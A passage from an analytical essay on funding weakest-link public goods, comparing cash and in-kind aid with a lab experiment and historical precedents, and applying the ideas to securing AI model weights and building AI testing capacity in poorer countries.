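| 55% (best for H) | 1.49 | 78% | 5.44 | 0.88 |
| 67% (best for the pair) | 1.79 | 83% | 5.35 | 1.07 |

H stops at about 55% because it ignores what L gains from further help. Voluntary aid therefore falls about five percentage points short of the joint optimum but still captures roughly 94% of the combined gain. The shortfall could be much larger if several rich actors each waited for another to pay.

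### Cash or help in kind?

H could do some of L's work instead of paying part of L's costs. But L wants only 0.69 units in total, so if H supplies 0.5, L cuts its own effort to 0.19 and the total doesn't change. H can raise the total only by supplying more than 0.69 itself, and L then does nothing. H's best choice is to supply 1.61 units on each side at its own expense, which gives an 80% chance of success and a payoff of 4.78. That is better for H than doing nothing, but sharing costs gives H 5.44 because L still pays for part of its own work.

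In the example of the poor country, cash and help in kind have the same effect. With an income of 30, the country spends 15 on the public good. If it receives 10 in equipment, it spends only 10 of its own money on the good, which brings the level to 20. A gift of 10 in cash leads to the same level, because the country then spends 20 of its 40. The form matters only if the gift is larger than what the recipient would spend on the good after receiving the same amount in cash.

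In *Weakest-link public goods*, Vicary and Sandler (2002) theoretically compare giving cash with giving help in kind. They find that cash can leave both countries better off if the countries are equally efficient at producing the good.

*Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) tested the choice with 140 students in New Zealand. Each student played 30 rounds with the same partner, and each pair had 10 units of wealth per round. The rich player had 6.25 units and the poor player 3.75 when the gap was narrow, and 8.25 and 1.75 when it was wide.

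In each round, players first decided how much to give each other. Some pairs could give only cash, some could pay only into the partner's public project, and others could do either. Each player then divided what was left between consumption and their own project. The smaller project set the level of the public good for both. Donors couldn't attach conditions to their gifts.

According to the theory, the form of aid shouldn't matter. The rich player would give 1 unit when the gap is narrow and 3 when it is wide. In every case, the public good would reach a level of 3, and the payoffs would be 27 for the rich player and 25 for the poor one. The table gives averages for the last 20 rounds.

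| Gap | Aid allowed | Net aid | Level of the public good | Rich player's payoff | Poor player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | In kind | 0.94 | 2.20 | 22.1 | 20.3 |
| Narrow | Cash | 0.89 | 2.42 | 23.5 | 22.0 |
| Narrow | Either | 0.91 | 2.36 | 23.1 | 21.5 |
| Wide | In kind | 2.73 | 2.77 | 25.7 | 23.1 |
| Wide | Cash | 2.82 | 2.46 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Wide | Either | 2.92 | 2.89 | 26.4 | 24.2 |

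Cash worked better than aid in kind when the gap between the rich and poor players was narrow. Both players then had to put their own money into the poor player's project, and pairs wasted more when aid came in kind because their two projects more often ended up at different sizes. Aid in kind worked better when the gap was wide. The rich player then had to pay for almost all of the poor player's project, and poor players who received cash tended to spend some of it on themselves.

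Rich players who could choose between giving cash and giving in kind strongly preferred to give in kind. They did so in 89% of their transfers when the gap was wide, and in 76% when it was narrow, even though cash produced better results for both players when the gap was narrow. Lei and colleagues suggest that donors like to control how the recipient uses the money.

Each condition had only 10 to 18 pairs, so the difference of about 0.2 in the narrow case is weaker evidence than it may seem. The experiment also had no pairs without aid, so the results can only be compared with predictions based on the payoffs. When the gap is narrow, two selfish players without aid should reach a level of 2 and earn 25 and 19. Rich players who gave aid across a narrow gap earned less than predicted without it. When the gap is wide, players without aid should reach a level of 1 and earn 19 and 9, and both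 players did much better than that with aid. This suggests that donors should concentrate on countries that are far behind.

The experiment provides little evidence about actors like L, because its rich and poor players cared equally about the public good. If a frontier developer neglects security because security measures would delay its work, cash wouldn't help much either, but a less disruptive way of securing its model weights might.

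### When the best effort decides

Under the best-shot rule, a transfer to the poorer country takes money away from the country that provides the good. Jayaraman and Kanbur conclude that a self-interested donor should give no cash for a best-shot good and should spend the money on the good instead. Under the summation rule, the donor should fund the recipient if the recipient can produce the good more cheaply, and otherwise should produce it itself.

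The best-shot advice assumes that the result reaches everyone. Jayaraman and Kanbur ask whether research in rich countries will meet the needs of poor ones, whether it will be free, and whether poor countries will be able to use it. These worries also apply to AI. Safeguards that work in English can fail in Yoruba, and a free testing tool is of little use to an institute with no engineers or compute.

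Making results usable can cost more than producing them. The World Bank figures that Arce and Sandler cite imply that donors spent about $5 billion a year on transnational public goods and another $11 billion on preparing countries to use them.

### Smallpox and Soviet uranium

The smallpox campaign is the best-known success of aid for a weakest-link good. When it began in earnest in 1967, there were 10 to 15 million cases a year in 31 countries and territories. According to the Center for Global Development, the campaign cost $23 million a year until 1979. Donors paid $98 million, about a third of the total, and the affected countries paid $200 million.

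Much of the help for the smallpox campaign came in kind, including vaccines and kits for collecting specimens. A new forked needle made vaccination easier. By 1973 only five countries still had the disease, and the campaign concentrated on finding and containing outbreaks there. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977. The United States now saves the equivalent of its total contribution every 26 days because it no longer vaccinates people against smallpox or treats the disease. Even so, the campaign nearly failed for lack of international support.

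The second precedent is American help to a former enemy. In 1991 the US Congress set aside up to $400 million to help the collapsing Soviet Union secure and dismantle its nuclear weapons, and the programme continued for more than two decades. In 1994 American teams flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly protected plant in Kazakhstan. By the end of 1996, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent all the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

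Theft of nuclear material resembles theft of model weights because one failure anywhere can endanger everyone. The United States therefore had good reason to help Russia secure its material, even though Russia was still a military rival. But the uranium from Kazakhstan had to be moved only once, while Russia's own stocks need guards indefinitely, and Russia ended most of the joint security work in 2014. Helping an AI developer protect its weights would be an ongoing task, more like guarding the Russian stocks, because attackers keep improving.

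### Does AI aid reach the weakest relevant link?

Suppose three developers' yearly risks of theft are again 2%, 5% and 30%, and a donor can pay for three security upgrades, each of which halves one developer's risk. The chance of a year without a theft starts at 65%. Giving each developer one upgrade raises it to 82%, while giving all three to the least secure developer raises it to 90%. If the donor spends the money in a country with no frontier developer, the chance stays at 65%, however poor that country is.

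Most international help with AI goes to countries in that last group. Blomquist and colleagues describe a UN advisory body's report that treats institutional capacity and development infrastructure as public goods in their own right. China sponsored a UN resolution on building AI capacity in 2024. Such programmes may do a lot for health, education and economic growth, but they can't do much to stop the theft of frontier weights or the release of a dangerous model, because few of the countries they help have developers that could build one.

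The same help could matter much more for other tasks. A country that can investigate AI accidents may notice a problem before it spreads, and one with its own testers can check models in its own languages. Free testing software such as the AI Security Institute's makes it cheaper to start, but Blomquist and colleagues note that the expertise to apply safety knowledge is concentrated in a few institutions and regions. Kenya's institute would gain more from training that let it run the next joint test itself than from another invitation to write tasks for Singapore to run.

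New institutes also need lasting help. A grant for one round of tests is useful once, as moving the Kazakh uranium was, but models change every few months, so the tests have to be repeated.

Companies can give help in kind, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had restricted because of its hacking ability, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Helping an organisation that is already capable can make sense, as with Mozilla, which made 271 fixes to Firefox. One repair to a widely used program can protect everyone who installs the update, so finding and fixing the flaw is close to a best-shot task.

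A hospital that is a year behind on its updates gets no protection from a new software fix, and publishing the fix may show attackers where the flaw was. The least prepared users therefore probably need something quite different from access to a frontier model. Aid might pay for someone to replace their old equipment or keep their software up to date.

Sharing a restricted model also adds places it can leak from. In April, for example, outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor. Each new recipient should be able to protect the model at least as well as it protects anything else, which rules out some of the organisations that need help most.

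### Can aid backfire?

Helping a rival with safety could also help it compete. H gains 1.11 by paying half of L's costs, so it should still help unless it would lose more than that in business. Security tools are probably safe to share, since they protect a model without making it more capable. Sharing alignment methods is riskier because many of them also improve the product.

Aid may also encourage recipients to neglect safety. Glazer and Kondo (2012), in *Governmental Transfers and Altruistic Private Transfers*, analyse the "Good Samaritan" problem, in which someone who expects help does less to avoid needing it. Threatening to withdraw help may not work, because a donor who cares about the recipient, or shares the danger, would suffer by carrying out the threat.

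A recipient can also exaggerate its reluctance. Suppose L convinces H that it values success at only 1. H then does best to pay 79% of L's costs instead of 55%. L's payoff rises from 0.88 to 1.25 and H's falls from 5.44 to 5.11, while the chance of success rises from 78% to 79%. In this example the pretence is unfair to H but doesn't make anyone less safe. It would do more harm if L kept its effort low for years to make the claim believable.

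Cooperation between donors can make this worse. *Funding Global Public Goods* models donors who pay a recipient to carry out a project such as reducing emissions. It finds that when donors with similar preferences fund the project jointly, the recipient can keep a large surplus. Donors could limit this by paying a fixed share of verified costs, so that the recipient gets nothing unless it does the work. They could also offer the same terms to developers that are already careful, although they would then pay for some work that would have happened anyway.

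Finally, aid can increase the donor's influence. An institute that learns to test models with British, American or Chinese tools will tend to adopt the donor's view of what counts as a failure. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may set safety standards that mainly serve their own interests and preserve their technological lead.

This matters less for a tool that anyone can inspect and modify than for a service the donor can switch off. Self-interest also makes aid for weakest-link goods dependable, since the donor loses too if the recipient fails. Political influence is a less reliable motive because donors then favour countries whose votes or markets they want, which may not be the countries where an accident or a theft is most likely.
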